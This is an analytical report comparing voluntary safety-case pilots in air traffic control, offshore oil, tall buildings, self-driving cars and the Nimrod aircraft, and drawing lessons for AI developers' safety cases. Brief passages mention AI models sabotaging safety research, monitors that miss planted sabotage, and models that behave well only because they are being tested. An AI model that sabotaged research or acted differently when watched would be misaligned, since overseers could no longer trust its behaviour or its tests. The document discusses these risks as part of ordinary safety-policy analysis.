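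EUROCONTROL kept checking the claims after the change, with mixed results. Izquierdo (2004), in *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004*, estimated the technical risk at 2.93 × 10⁻¹¹ fatal accidents per flight hour, about 85 times lower than the target. The estimate for all causes was between 0.81 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.97 × 10⁻⁹, within the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹. But mistakes by pilots and controllers made up nearly all of that risk, and countries weren't reporting all the mistakes. The upper estimate was also more than three times the previous year's, partly because more countries had reported.

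Izquierdo called the operation "tolerably safe" on the available evidence, but said there wasn't enough information to be properly confident about the total risk or about whether flying was still as safe as before the change. EUROCONTROL could measure how accurately aircraft held their height, but it relied on people to report their own mistakes. Having an agreed number made this gap in the evidence obvious but didn't provide the missing data.

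### The FAA's trials of safety management

In 2007 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting airlines and airports to try out safety management systems, which are different from safety cases. These systems are routines for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them, checking whether the remedy worked and training staff.

An airline can have an excellent safety management system without ever making a safety case, which is an argument that a particular aircraft or route is safe enough. AI companies' safety frameworks are closer to management systems than to safety cases. A safety case still needs the routines of a management system, because someone has to notice when its assumptions stop being true.

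Airlines in the trial built their safety management systems in stages, starting with a plan and known problems, then looking for new ones. In February 2009, a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 with a law that told the FAA to require safety management systems at airlines. The FAA issued the rule in January 2015. It gave airlines about three years to comply and let them build on their existing safety programmes, so the volunteers could use the work they had already done.

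More than 20 airports took part in the airport trials. The FAA proposed a rule in 2010 that would have covered every airport it certifies for airline service, but it later narrowed the plan to busier airports and those with international traffic. It issued the final rule in February 2023, about 16 years after the trials began.

The trials probably helped the FAA write rules that companies could follow, but they don't seem to have been enough to get the rules issued quickly. Airlines got a binding rule eight years sooner than airports, and the most obvious difference is that Congress ordered the airline rule after a fatal crash. Anthropic hopes governments will turn good voluntary practice into law, but on this evidence that could take a long time unless something goes wrong.

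### What AI pilots lack

The table compares the conditions for the three safety cases with those for Anthropic's 2025 pilot. It leaves out the FAA's trials because they didn't involve safety cases.

| | SR-Can | UK EPR assessment | EUROCONTROL's case | Anthropic's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reviewer | Two national regulators | Nuclear and environmental regulators | EUROCONTROL's own safety commission | METR and an internal team |
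| Reviewer's power over the real decision | Advised the government | Could refuse approval | Advised the council | None |
| Numerical target | One in a million per year | Targets in the regulators' published principles | 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour | None |
| Next decision | Application, planned for 2009, made in 2011 | Site licence, when an operator applied | Changeover on 24 January 2002 | Required case, with no date; duty later removed |
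| Change in the system meanwhile | Same basic design | Controlled changes to one design | Same flight levels and distance | Two newer models before publication |

A regulator that reads a draft can tell the writer what the final version will need. Swedish regulators, for example, told SKB that its quality assurance wasn't good enough for a licence application, which they would judge themselves. METR has often said that an argument is weak, but it can't say what would be enough, because developers don't need its approval. The EU's AI Office is better placed to do so. It doesn't approve models before release, but it already receives developers' justifications of risk, and it could discuss trial versions with them and publish what it expects.

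An AI regulator would need people who can review safety cases well. Buhl and colleagues list this capacity among the main things that AI regulators and developers still lack. The Swedish regulators had the same difficulty on a smaller scale and used SR-Can to practise. An AI regulator could practise on a pilot report in the same way, and would learn more if the developer let it rerun some of the tests, as the Swedish regulators reran SKB's calculations.

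Numerical targets are harder to copy. SKB could connect a dose of radiation to a risk of cancer, and EUROCONTROL could measure how far aircraft strayed from their assigned heights. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a model will sabotage safety research. For periods when the number stops being useful, the Swedish rules offer an alternative by requiring the company to show that each barrier works and that it has taken reasonable steps to reduce the harm. EUROCONTROL's separate limit for technical errors suggests that a regulator could also set a target for something it can measure, such as how often monitors miss planted acts of sabotage, and admit that it has no number for the rest of the risk.

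A date for the real submission gives everyone a deadline for resolving the open questions, but it also tempts them to settle for less, as Oskarshamn feared. Anthropic lacked such a deadline because a model might have triggered the duty it was rehearsing for in six months or three years.

The greatest difference is how fast AI changes. SKB could spend three years answering its critics because the copper, clay and rock at Forsmark changed little in that time, but parts of Anthropic's argument were out of date within a year. If a reviewer finds a fault in an argument about one model, the developer may move on to a different argument before it can fix the fault. Criticisms of the general method and of the company's safeguards are therefore likely to stay useful for longer than criticisms of claims about a particular model.

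An AI model may also behave well only because it is being tested, a problem SKB's engineers didn't face when they crush-tested their canisters. But AI developers can check their predictions much sooner than SKB's engineers, who will never see whether their repository lasts 100,000 years. A developer can run the same model through thousands of situations in an afternoon, change one detail and run it again. It can also compare its predictions with what the model does in public use, and find out within months if they were wrong.

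## Voluntary schemes in offshore oil, tall buildings and self-driving cars

Companies in offshore oil, housing and self-driving cars have also done safety work before the law required it, with mixed results. In the British North Sea, six oil companies wrote trial safety cases before a rule required them, and the rule seems to have worked fairly well. American oil companies had a voluntary safety programme for about 16 years, and the government made it compulsory only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Landlords and builders in England tried out new building safety rules in advance but published little about what they learned. When the American government invited self-driving car companies to assess their own safety in public, very few did at first.

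The British oil companies knew that a regulator would soon judge their work and could shut down a platform that failed. Neither American scheme put companies under that pressure.

### Piper Alpha and the first repairs

On 6 July 1988 a new shift on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, tried to restart a pump. Because the permit system had failed, they didn't know that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) recounts that the explosion disabled the control room and main power supply, and that many emergency systems didn't work. The fire then burst a gas pipe from a neighbouring platform. Some of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, where smoke got in and nobody organised an evacuation. The disaster killed 167 people. Of the 61 survivors, 28 escaped from the block using ropes and hoses or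 jumping into the sea.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and published his report in November 1990. Long before that, oil companies had started reviewing their permit systems and checking the positions of their emergency shutdown valves, because Piper Alpha had shown that a valve's exact position could be critical. By November 1991 they had checked 400 valves and moved 150. Before the disaster, only ten North Sea installations had equipment for shutting off a pipeline on the seabed. After further safety assessments, the companies installed another 57 sets for more than £250 million.

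A few companies looked at their platforms more broadly. In 1988, Amoco set up a task force of senior engineers and safety specialists, which picked areas for a series of safety studies. The company's safety manager later called this work a valuable source of information for its safety cases. The industry's trade association, UKOOA, proposed formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*.

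Some of this work was compulsory, because the government had issued regulations on emergency valves in 1989, and most of it was engineering. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over offshore safety in 1991, later had researchers interview managers at 21 oil and drilling companies. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (HSE, 1995) reports that most of them considered the early repairs important but thought later changes in procedures, attitudes and safety management mattered more. The companies had quickly fixed the faults that Piper Alpha exposed but had done much less to find out what else could destroy a platform.

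### Six guinea pigs

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The central one was that operators should write a safety case for every installation and get the regulator to accept it. The head of HSE's offshore division recalled two years later that the government had agreed to all 106 at once (Barrell, 1992, in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). The government also wrote to the companies asking them to act on any recommendations that didn't need a new law. A minister told Parliament that every operator had replied by January 1992 (Hansard, 1992).

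Operators therefore knew they would have to submit their safety cases by the end of 1993 and have them accepted by the end of 1995, or risk a shutdown. But the regulations didn't exist yet, even in draft, so companies had to start without knowing the details. UKOOA wrote a procedure for them to follow. No official body had approved or objected to it, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). The regulator also met informally with BP, Shell, Chevron and Conoco, which gave those companies some idea of what it wanted.

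BP had more than 20 safety cases to write. It rushed one ahead as a pilot, for the Forties Charlie platform, to check that its method worked. Mike Payne, who managed BP's safety team, said the pilot revealed a few places where the company could improve the method and use its people better. This was useful because there weren't enough safety experts in the North Sea, and some people regarded as experts weren't very good.

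Wendes (1992), a BP engineer, reports in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment & Preparation of Offshore Safety Cases* that the central team had about 30 full-time members at its peak in 1991. About ten more people worked full-time on safety cases in the groups that ran the platforms. BP then cut the central team to four and gave most of the work to those groups, because it wanted the people who ran a platform to regard the safety case as their own.

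The deadlines also forced BP to do some studies in the wrong order. Cullen had called for four urgent studies of each platform, covering fire, smoke and gas, emergency systems, and escape. The fire study should have come first because the other three depended on it. But BP had to finish the escape studies for 25 installations in about eight months, so it couldn't wait for the fire studies.

Wendes also warned that the numerical risk estimates the regulator wanted can look comprehensive and authoritative, and that people soon forget how many assumptions went into them. BP refused to use software that produced a risk figure without helping engineers understand how an accident might happen.

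Apart from BP's internal pilot, six operators volunteered "guinea pig" safety cases. Shell offered Cormorant A, which its platform manager thought was possibly the most complex platform in the British North Sea. It produced oil, pumped oil from other fields to shore, and housed Shell's local air traffic control. The manager reasoned that if Shell could write a case for Cormorant A, it would have a model for all its other platforms.

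The best-documented of the six is AH001, a floating production vessel that Amerada Hess had converted from a drilling rig. The company started its case in early 1991 and submitted it in January 1992, a month before the government published draft regulations. Its engineers studied 36 ways in which oil, gas or other dangerous substances might escape. They also studied loads that a crane might drop, and concluded that the only dangerous place for one to land was on the flexible pipes connecting the vessel to the seabed. The company then changed its routes for moving loads, improved its loading procedures, and added fire protection to the equipment that separates oil from gas.

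HSE reviewed the trial case, and Amerada Hess revised it before formally submitting it in June 1993 (Knott (1993), in *Experiences of U.K. safety changes*). The company could therefore correct its mistakes before they put its licence to operate at risk. The vessel was an easier test than Cormorant A because its wells were far from the crew and it already included design changes made after Piper Alpha.

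### What the British rule added

HSE changed several parts of the draft regulations after receiving about 100 responses, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadlines Set for New U.K. Offshore Safety Rules* (1992). One change concerned the temporary refuge, where a crew could shelter from fire and smoke. BP had complained that a standard meant for large platforms might not suit small ones, and that companies might spend too much effort on the refuge and neglect other dangers. In the final version, HSE accepted that getting people off quickly might be better on some small platforms than building a shelter that could resist a long fire.

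The pilots were probably not the only reason for this change. Many other organisations commented, and Barrell says HSE had already recognised that Cullen's analysis was mainly about large platforms. But BP could say from experience which parts of the draft were hard to apply.

The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* mostly came into force on 31 May 1993. By the submission deadline that November, HSE had received 214 of the 215 safety cases it expected, and the last was delayed on its way from Norway (Hansard, *Offshore Safety*). HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the end of November 1995, when it became illegal to operate without an accepted case (Oil & Gas Journal, *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

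Requiring the regulator's acceptance was a change from the rules for onshore chemical plants in Britain, which only had to give the regulator certain information about their major hazards. Offshore companies had to demonstrate that they had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. Barrell argued that it would be inconsistent for the authorities to demand such a demonstration and then not decide whether to accept it.

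HSE needed more people to make these decisions. Its offshore division grew from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and it aimed for about 400 by April 1994. The government planned to raise the budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years.

Many of the first cases were poor. Some had missing pages, and some companies had submitted theirs without approval from anyone in authority. By March 1995 HSE had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before it would accept their cases, and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. According to Hudson, in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, HSE first reviewed 64 cases as "exemplars", including an early one from every company, and then asked the companies to apply what they had learned to the rest. This was in effect a second, compulsory round of trials.

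Hudson, who worked for HSE, says a common fault was that different people, including outside consultants, had written different sections. The cases then lacked an argument connecting the hazards to the risks, and the risks to a plan for reducing them, even if the study of each subject was good.

### Did the North Sea become safer?

The cases led to a lot of physical work. Shell's 29 cases cost £1 million to £1.5 million each to write, and the company then had to spend an average of about £20 million per installation fixing problems it found while preparing them.

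HSE also used the companies' calculations to compare the risk on 13 installations before and after planned repairs. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 per cent, and most of that reduction came from three old platforms. These figures were predictions, and some of the repairs weren't finished. HSE was also evaluating its own regulations, although it hired Aberdeen University researchers to run the surveys.

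Nobody could say how much of the improvement came from the law. Nine of the 21 companies in the survey said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. HSE pointed out that companies had probably done some of their earlier work because they expected the regulations. If so, some of the "voluntary" improvements were partly due to the regulations.

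Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued that companies had effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in private negotiations and resisted any rule with specific targets (Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered*). Letting companies help write a rule is dangerous because the people who know most about a platform are also the people who will have to pay for the repairs. But UKOOA had supported formal safety assessments and didn't stop the government from requiring safety cases that led to very expensive work, so the industry didn't get everything it might have wanted.

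### The American programme

In the United States, the oil industry's trade association wrote RP 75, a voluntary standard for managing offshore safety. It dates from about 1994, since API (2019) gave it a 25-year history in December 2019. A company that followed the standard would analyse hazards, write down its operating procedures, control changes to its equipment and maintain it, among other things. Like the airline programmes that the FAA encouraged, RP 75 was a management system rather than a safety case.

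There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many companies used the voluntary programme. The government's *SEMS Fact Sheet* says that many large operators had such a programme, but that being voluntary limited how well it worked. In Britain, by contrast, HSE could account for all 215 safety cases the day after the deadline.

A good count wouldn't have settled whether the scheme was working either. Imagine 100 rigs, 70 of them run by companies that follow the standard and 30 by companies that don't. A rig in the first group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, and a rig in the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected number of major accidents per year is:

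70 × 0.0001 + 30 × 0.001 = 0.007 + 0.03 = 0.037.

The industry could truthfully say that most rigs had joined, even though the 30 rigs outside the scheme account for about 81 per cent of the risk (0.03 of the 0.037).

The government began moving towards a rule in May 2006, when it asked for comments on several options. It received only eight. One respondent wanted the programme to stay voluntary, and three preferred that but would accept a partial requirement. The other four wanted the government to require a comprehensive programme, according to the later proposal, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems*.

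In June 2009 the government proposed to require only four parts of the standard. Officials had often found poor discipline and too little awareness of risk in reports of past incidents, and they expected these four parts to improve both, according to *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis* by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), now the offshore regulator. This was a sensible way to reduce the kinds of accident that had already happened, but a less reliable way to prepare for a new kind of disaster.

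In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. That October the government made all thirteen parts of RP 75 compulsory by adopting the industry's own text into law (Federal Register (2010)). Operators had until November 2011 to set up a programme and until November 2013 to submit their first audit. BSEE later announced a rule requiring accredited outside auditors.

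The voluntary standard may have delayed the rule. Half of the people who commented in 2006 preferred to keep the programme voluntary, and they could point to a standard that companies were already free to use. But the standard also made the rule much easier to write once the government decided to act. Officials turned the standard into law about six months after the explosion, which would have been very difficult if they had needed to invent thirteen sets of requirements.

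Deepwater Horizon was drilling for BP, which had run the careful pilot on Forties Charlie two decades earlier. So we can't simply blame the disaster on small companies that ignored the standard. The disaster also suggests that a company can get very good at writing safety arguments in one country without becoming equally careful everywhere. In HSE's 1995 survey, 15 of the 16 oil companies said the British rules were improving their operations overseas.

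### After the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The government asked Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE, to review the building and fire safety rules. Her final report in 2018 called for a new system in which the people responsible for a high-rise residential building would have to show that it was safe.

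Some companies and public landlords agreed to start before Parliament acted. CIN Magazine reports that the Early Adopters Group included builders such as Barratt, Kier and Willmott Dixon and housing associations such as Peabody and L&Q. Manchester City Council's *Hackitt Review* describes the council as another early adopter. In early 2019 the group launched a charter whose signatories promised to put safety ahead of all other building priorities.

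Besides signing a charter, the group's members tested a confidential way for residents and contractors to report faults, tried to improve digital records of buildings, and developed a process for approving each phase of a building's design, construction and maintenance. A safety case for a block of flats would need all of these. A landlord can't show that the walls will stop a fire from spreading without knowing what is inside them, and residents may notice a broken fire door before anyone else.

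It is less clear whether the group tried out whole safety cases. Clarion, a large housing association, did draft a case with the consultancy Adelard, arguing that one of its higher-risk buildings was acceptably safe to live in. This account comes from Housing Today's *Adelard shares its approach to building safety case assurances*, which is sponsored content, so it describes the exercise as a success and says little about what was wrong with the building.

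The government set up a steering group in 2018 to push the industry to change. The group met every three months and questioned companies from across the industry, according to the Industry Safety Steering Group's *Building safety* (2022). As part of regulators' own preparation, researchers held workshops in 2019 on how a serious incident in a high-rise might unfold and what could stop it (HSE's *High Rise Residential Buildings*).

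In September 2021 HSE published its first set of principles for safety cases for high-rise buildings and warned that the law wasn't settled yet (HAALO, *Safety case principles*, 2021). HSE said in Specification Online's *Safety cases for high-rise buildings* (2022) that by January 2022 it had added material in response to suggestions from early adopters and others. So the trials influenced the official guidance. But the early adopters don't appear to have published their findings, and it's hard to tell which suggestions came from trials and which were just opinions.

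Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in April 2022, and the duty to prepare a safety case report took effect in January 2024. That June, Schulz, Johnson and colleagues wrote in *What we learned in developing an HRB safety case process* (2024) that detailed guidance on preparing a case was still missing, so their engineering firm, Arup, had developed its own method. North Sea operators, by contrast, had UKOOA's procedure more than a year before their regulations. If the early adopters' group had published even one complete trial case with the regulator's comments, other landlords might have saved a lot of effort.

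The new regulator also struggled to approve designs for new buildings on time. It admitted in the British Safety Council's *Building safety in practice* that applications often took longer than anyone wanted, though it said performance had since improved. Early adopters had worked on an approval process of their own, but a trial with a few willing companies can't show what happens when the whole industry applies. A regulator has to test its own capacity, as HSE did offshore when it practised on the 64 exemplars.

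### Self-assessments for self-driving cars

In the United States, a company doesn't need federal approval before it sells a new kind of car. The company itself certifies that the car meets federal standards, most of which assume a human driver. In September 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) therefore published guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, that listed 12 aspects of safety for a self-driving system and encouraged companies to describe how they dealt with each. The guidance presented these descriptions, called Voluntary Safety Self-Assessments, as a way to build public trust.

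At first only Waymo, Google's sister company, had published a safety self-assessment. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog said it read more like a marketing brochure than a detailed analysis, but at least Waymo had done something (Consumer Watchdog's *Companies' Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments*). When there were three assessments, he called them "slick marketing brochures" that didn't show which tests the cars had passed. By then 55 companies had permission to test self-driving cars in California, and Simpson thought there would have been 55 assessments if the voluntary approach were working, Consumer Watchdog reports.

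More companies joined later. NHTSA praised twelve by name (*U.S. Department of Transportation Recognizes Companies Publicly Releasing AV Safety Self-Assessments*), and its current index lists 26. These include most of the best-known American developers, though not Tesla, which was one of the 55 companies with a Californian permit. NHTSA says a listing doesn't mean it has endorsed or approved the company's document (*Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*). It has removed some links that no longer worked.

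Simpson's main complaint was that there were no real standards for what an assessment should contain. A company could truthfully write that its cars could detect pedestrians in a wide range of conditions, whether they missed one pedestrian in a thousand or one in ten million. The guidance didn't require the company to state a limit on misses, show that its cars met it, or explain why the limit was low enough. AI companies' system cards usually include test results, but they can leave out the same explanation.

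### From brochures to safety cases

Some developers later went much further, though the law didn't require it. In 2021 Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, published a framework for its safety case. The framework's main claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that a vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a company that people can trust. The framework divides each of these into more detailed claims. In 2025 Aurora said it had completed the case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston.

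Waymo described its approach to safety cases in 2023. Its standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it looks separately at hazards from the vehicle's design, from how the vehicle drives, and from how the service is run. Waymo also proposed checking both the argument and the evidence in a safety case to judge whether it is credible.

These frameworks are far better than the early self-assessments because a reader can see what the company would have to prove. But a framework only outlines a safety case. Aurora's public version sets out the claims without most of the evidence, so outsiders can't check whether the company has proved them. Anthropic's pilot report went further by applying its argument to a particular model and including much of the evidence.

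Binding rules for self-driving vehicles are now following the voluntary schemes. In April 2026 California approved an update of its rules, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls comprehensive. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that every manufacturer now faces stricter requirements for permits, safety cases and reporting. The update also allows heavy self-driving lorries on the state's roads for the first time.

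In California, a self-driving vehicle company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The company must also submit a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's readiness to operate it, Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports.

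The mileage alone couldn't show that a car is safe. Very roughly, Americans drive 100 million miles for each death on the road. A self-driving car that was ten times as dangerous as a human driver would cause one death every 10 million miles, so it would probably complete 50,000 miles without killing anyone. The company has to argue from other evidence, such as simulations, tests on closed tracks and less serious mistakes.

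On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It must test the system virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep reporting on how the vehicles perform after release (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative said in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's management system and later monitoring than on tests with strict pass marks.

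UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says the rules should prevent each country from setting its own separate rules. The motoring federation FIA welcomed them but called them the start of a developing system, not a definitive validation of the technology (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*). How demanding a safety case has to be depends on the official who judges it, so countries may still accept very different arguments.

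Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, after pilots of driverless passenger services.

The federal government in the United States has moved more slowly. NHTSA has made companies report certain crashes since 2021, but the self-assessments are still voluntary. In April 2024, Senator Markey's office (2024) published a letter complaining that the agency had not kept pace with the risks. California instead made the safety case binding, more than eight years after the federal guidance.

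### Rehearsal or substitute

The table compares the voluntary work in the four cases and what became of it.

| | British offshore oil | American offshore oil | Tall buildings in England | American self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Piper Alpha, 1988 | Industry standard, about 1994 | Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Federal guidance, 2017 |
| Voluntary work | Repairs and studies, then six trial safety cases | Safety management programmes | Trials of fault reporting, records and approvals; at least one draft case | Self-assessments; later, fuller frameworks |
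| Outside check | HSE reviewed at least one trial case | No government enforcement | Steering group questioned the industry | None by NHTSA |
| Binding rule | Cases due November 1993, acceptance needed from November 1995 | Programmes due November 2011 | Act passed in 2022, safety case duty from January 2024 | No federal rule; California required safety cases in 2026 |
| What carried over | Methods and a revised trial case | The standard itself | Suggestions for official guidance | Unclear |

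A trial seems most useful once the government has committed to a rule but hasn't finished writing it. Oil companies in Britain had good reason to find their mistakes, because HSE would find them later anyway. HSE could still change the draft rule when a company showed that part of it didn't work. In the American schemes, a company that looked hard for problems might have had to pay for repairs that its competitors could avoid.

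Voluntary schemes also work better when the volunteers take on something difficult and let others see the result. Shell chose its most complicated platform. A self-driving car company could choose which facts to put in its self-assessment, and the safest landlords could volunteer for a trial while the worst ones waited. HSE's exemplars avoided this self-selection by including every company.

One weakness of the comparison is that Britain's offshore trials followed a disaster that had killed 167 people. Politicians had already decided to act, so perhaps any reasonable trial would have led to a good rule. But the government had also decided to act after the Grenfell fire, and the trials that followed left landlords with much less guidance. A disaster may get a rule passed without ensuring that anyone learns much from the trials.

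It's also hard to prove that a voluntary scheme has delayed a rule, because nobody knows what the government would have done without it. NHTSA might not have written a rule for self-driving cars even if it had never asked for self-assessments. A better warning sign is that the government treats the voluntary scheme as its policy, sets no date for replacing it, and doesn't record who has stayed out. NHTSA lists participants, but its scheme otherwise fits this description well, as did the American offshore programme before 2006.

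By this standard, an AI safety case written for Europe's AI Office has a better chance of improving a rule than one written only for the American public, because no American state has set a date for requiring one. An American developer that publishes an excellent pilot might show lawmakers what to require, as the oil industry's standard eventually did, but it might also persuade them that companies are managing well enough by themselves.

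## How a safety case can give false reassurance

A safety case can wrongly convince engineers that they don't need to worry about a machine, much as a voluntary scheme can convince lawmakers that they don't need a law. Engineers were falsely reassured in this way about the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. Three organisations spent nearly four years on its safety case and finished in March 2005. Eighteen months later, one of the aircraft caught fire in flight, killing all 14 people on board.

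### A hazard that was already on the list

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan. Some of the fuel had probably overflowed into a bay low in the fuselage and met a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew couldn't reach the bay, which had no automatic system for putting out fires.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traced the danger to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. He concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

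BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a team at the Ministry of Defence did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrods' base had taken part, and that very few knew the document existed.

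BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Some hazards were both, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. At meetings in 2004 BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately didn't disclose how much it had left undone. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which hadn't read them carefully, then rated H73 "Tolerable".

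Someone had identified the risk of fire and recorded it as hazard H73. The process failed afterwards, when three organisations each had a chance to ask what was known about H73 and none did so properly.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. When people already believe a system is safe, they see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, which they can complete most quickly by marking the hazard "Tolerable".

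The 30-year record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The permanent refuelling system was only about half that old, and the air force had begun flying the ageing fleet much harder in the late 1990s. People had grown used to fuel leaks. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He still called safety cases invaluable. He recommended that the ministry keep them, write them itself with help from crews and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Anthropic called its pilot a risk report for a similar reason. Renaming is the easiest of these changes and probably the least useful. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better case either. The Nimrod's second safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human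 Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency of people who set out to support a conclusion to notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest. A system's designers already believe it is safe. Leveson argued that safety engineers are useful because they try to show that it isn't, whereas a safety case requires them to argue that it is.

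An engineer can honestly give two very different impressions of the same aircraft, depending on the question she is asked. If she has to show that a hot pipe near a fuel tank is safe, she will probably find that it has never caused a fire. But if she has to explain how the pipe could cause a fire, she will look for places where fuel might leak onto it.

Haddon-Cave made much the same point when he listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among a dozen faults of military safety cases. He was also wary of the diagrams engineers use to set out these arguments, because the top box usually contains the claim that the system is safe, and everything below exists to support it.

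*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, which defends safety cases, accepts that Leveson gives useful reminders of the method's limits, but argues that she gives too much weight to the Nimrod and that data from the North Sea contradict her. The North Sea evidence isn't conclusive, since some of the best of it is companies' own predictions. Sujan (2016) cites two studies, one of them Leveson's, that found little evidence that safety cases work as a tool for regulators, but neither side has anything like a controlled trial.

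The more useful replies to this problem change how people write the safety case. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, told Haddon-Cave's inquiry that the top claim should be that the risks are under control, and that the case should show where they aren't. An engineer then has to work through the hazards one at a time. The Nimrod's safety case could not have supported this claim, because 40 per cent of the hazards were still open.

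The writers can also record their doubts next to each claim, including evidence they wanted and couldn't get. This makes a weakness harder to forget, but a company can still ignore a recorded doubt, such as the word "Open" beside hazard H73 in the Nimrod safety case.

Finally, the company can give someone the job of proving the case wrong. Tim Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person who can build it and another who can attack it, and that the second is often missing. OpenAI's guidelines follow this approach with written dissents. But QinetiQ was supposed to check the Nimrod case and didn't read it, so giving someone the job isn't enough. A reviewer should have to list the attacks they tried, including the ones that failed.

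These replies answer much of Leveson's objection. They don't remove the bias altogether, because someone still has to decide which hazards to list and when to stop looking for more.

### Hospital teams who tried it voluntarily

British hospitals provide a test of whether people find real dangers when no regulator makes them look. In a study published in *BMJ Quality and Safety*, Elisa Liberati and colleagues examined National Health Service teams that wrote safety cases as part of an improvement programme called Safer Clinical Systems. Each team assessed one pathway of care, the series of steps that staff follow in treating a particular group of patients. The researchers analysed 143 interviews and 13 of the finished safety cases.

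Most participants liked the idea of looking for risks before they caused harm and collecting them in one document. The work helped the teams find hazards, including some that nobody had noticed before. It also took time and skills that hospitals were short of.

Deciding what to do next was harder. Front-line staff couldn't fix every hazard they found, and some seemed to be beyond the control of even the hospital's board. Senior managers had to decide whether to spend money on a risk that a team had predicted or on a problem that had already hurt patients. They might understandably choose the second, and an AI company with a list of possible dangers and a current security incident would face the same choice.

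The Health Foundation, the charity that funded the programme, expects a safety case to cover controls as well as risks, but the hospital teams made much more progress on the risks than on the controls. By contrast, the ministry could have ordered changes to the Nimrod aircraft, but nobody preparing its safety case asked the people who flew it. The study of the hospital programme relied on interviews and documents, so it can't show whether patients became safer.

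### What AI researchers left out

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, safety case specialists at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method.

The main complaint is that most proposed safety cases for AI start too late, when the model is nearly ready. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to release. To a safety engineer, this is like arguing that an aircraft is safe because it didn't crash on its test flights. An aircraft engine is safe because its makers took care over many decisions while designing and building it. Tests before release, such as checking what happens when a bird hits the propeller, are only part of the argument for its safety.

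Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. To address the danger that a model helps someone make a weapon, the developer would start with what the model might learn from its training data. It would then explain how later training discourages harmful answers, admit that this works imperfectly, and add further protection. Someone would then have to take responsibility for accepting the remaining risk.

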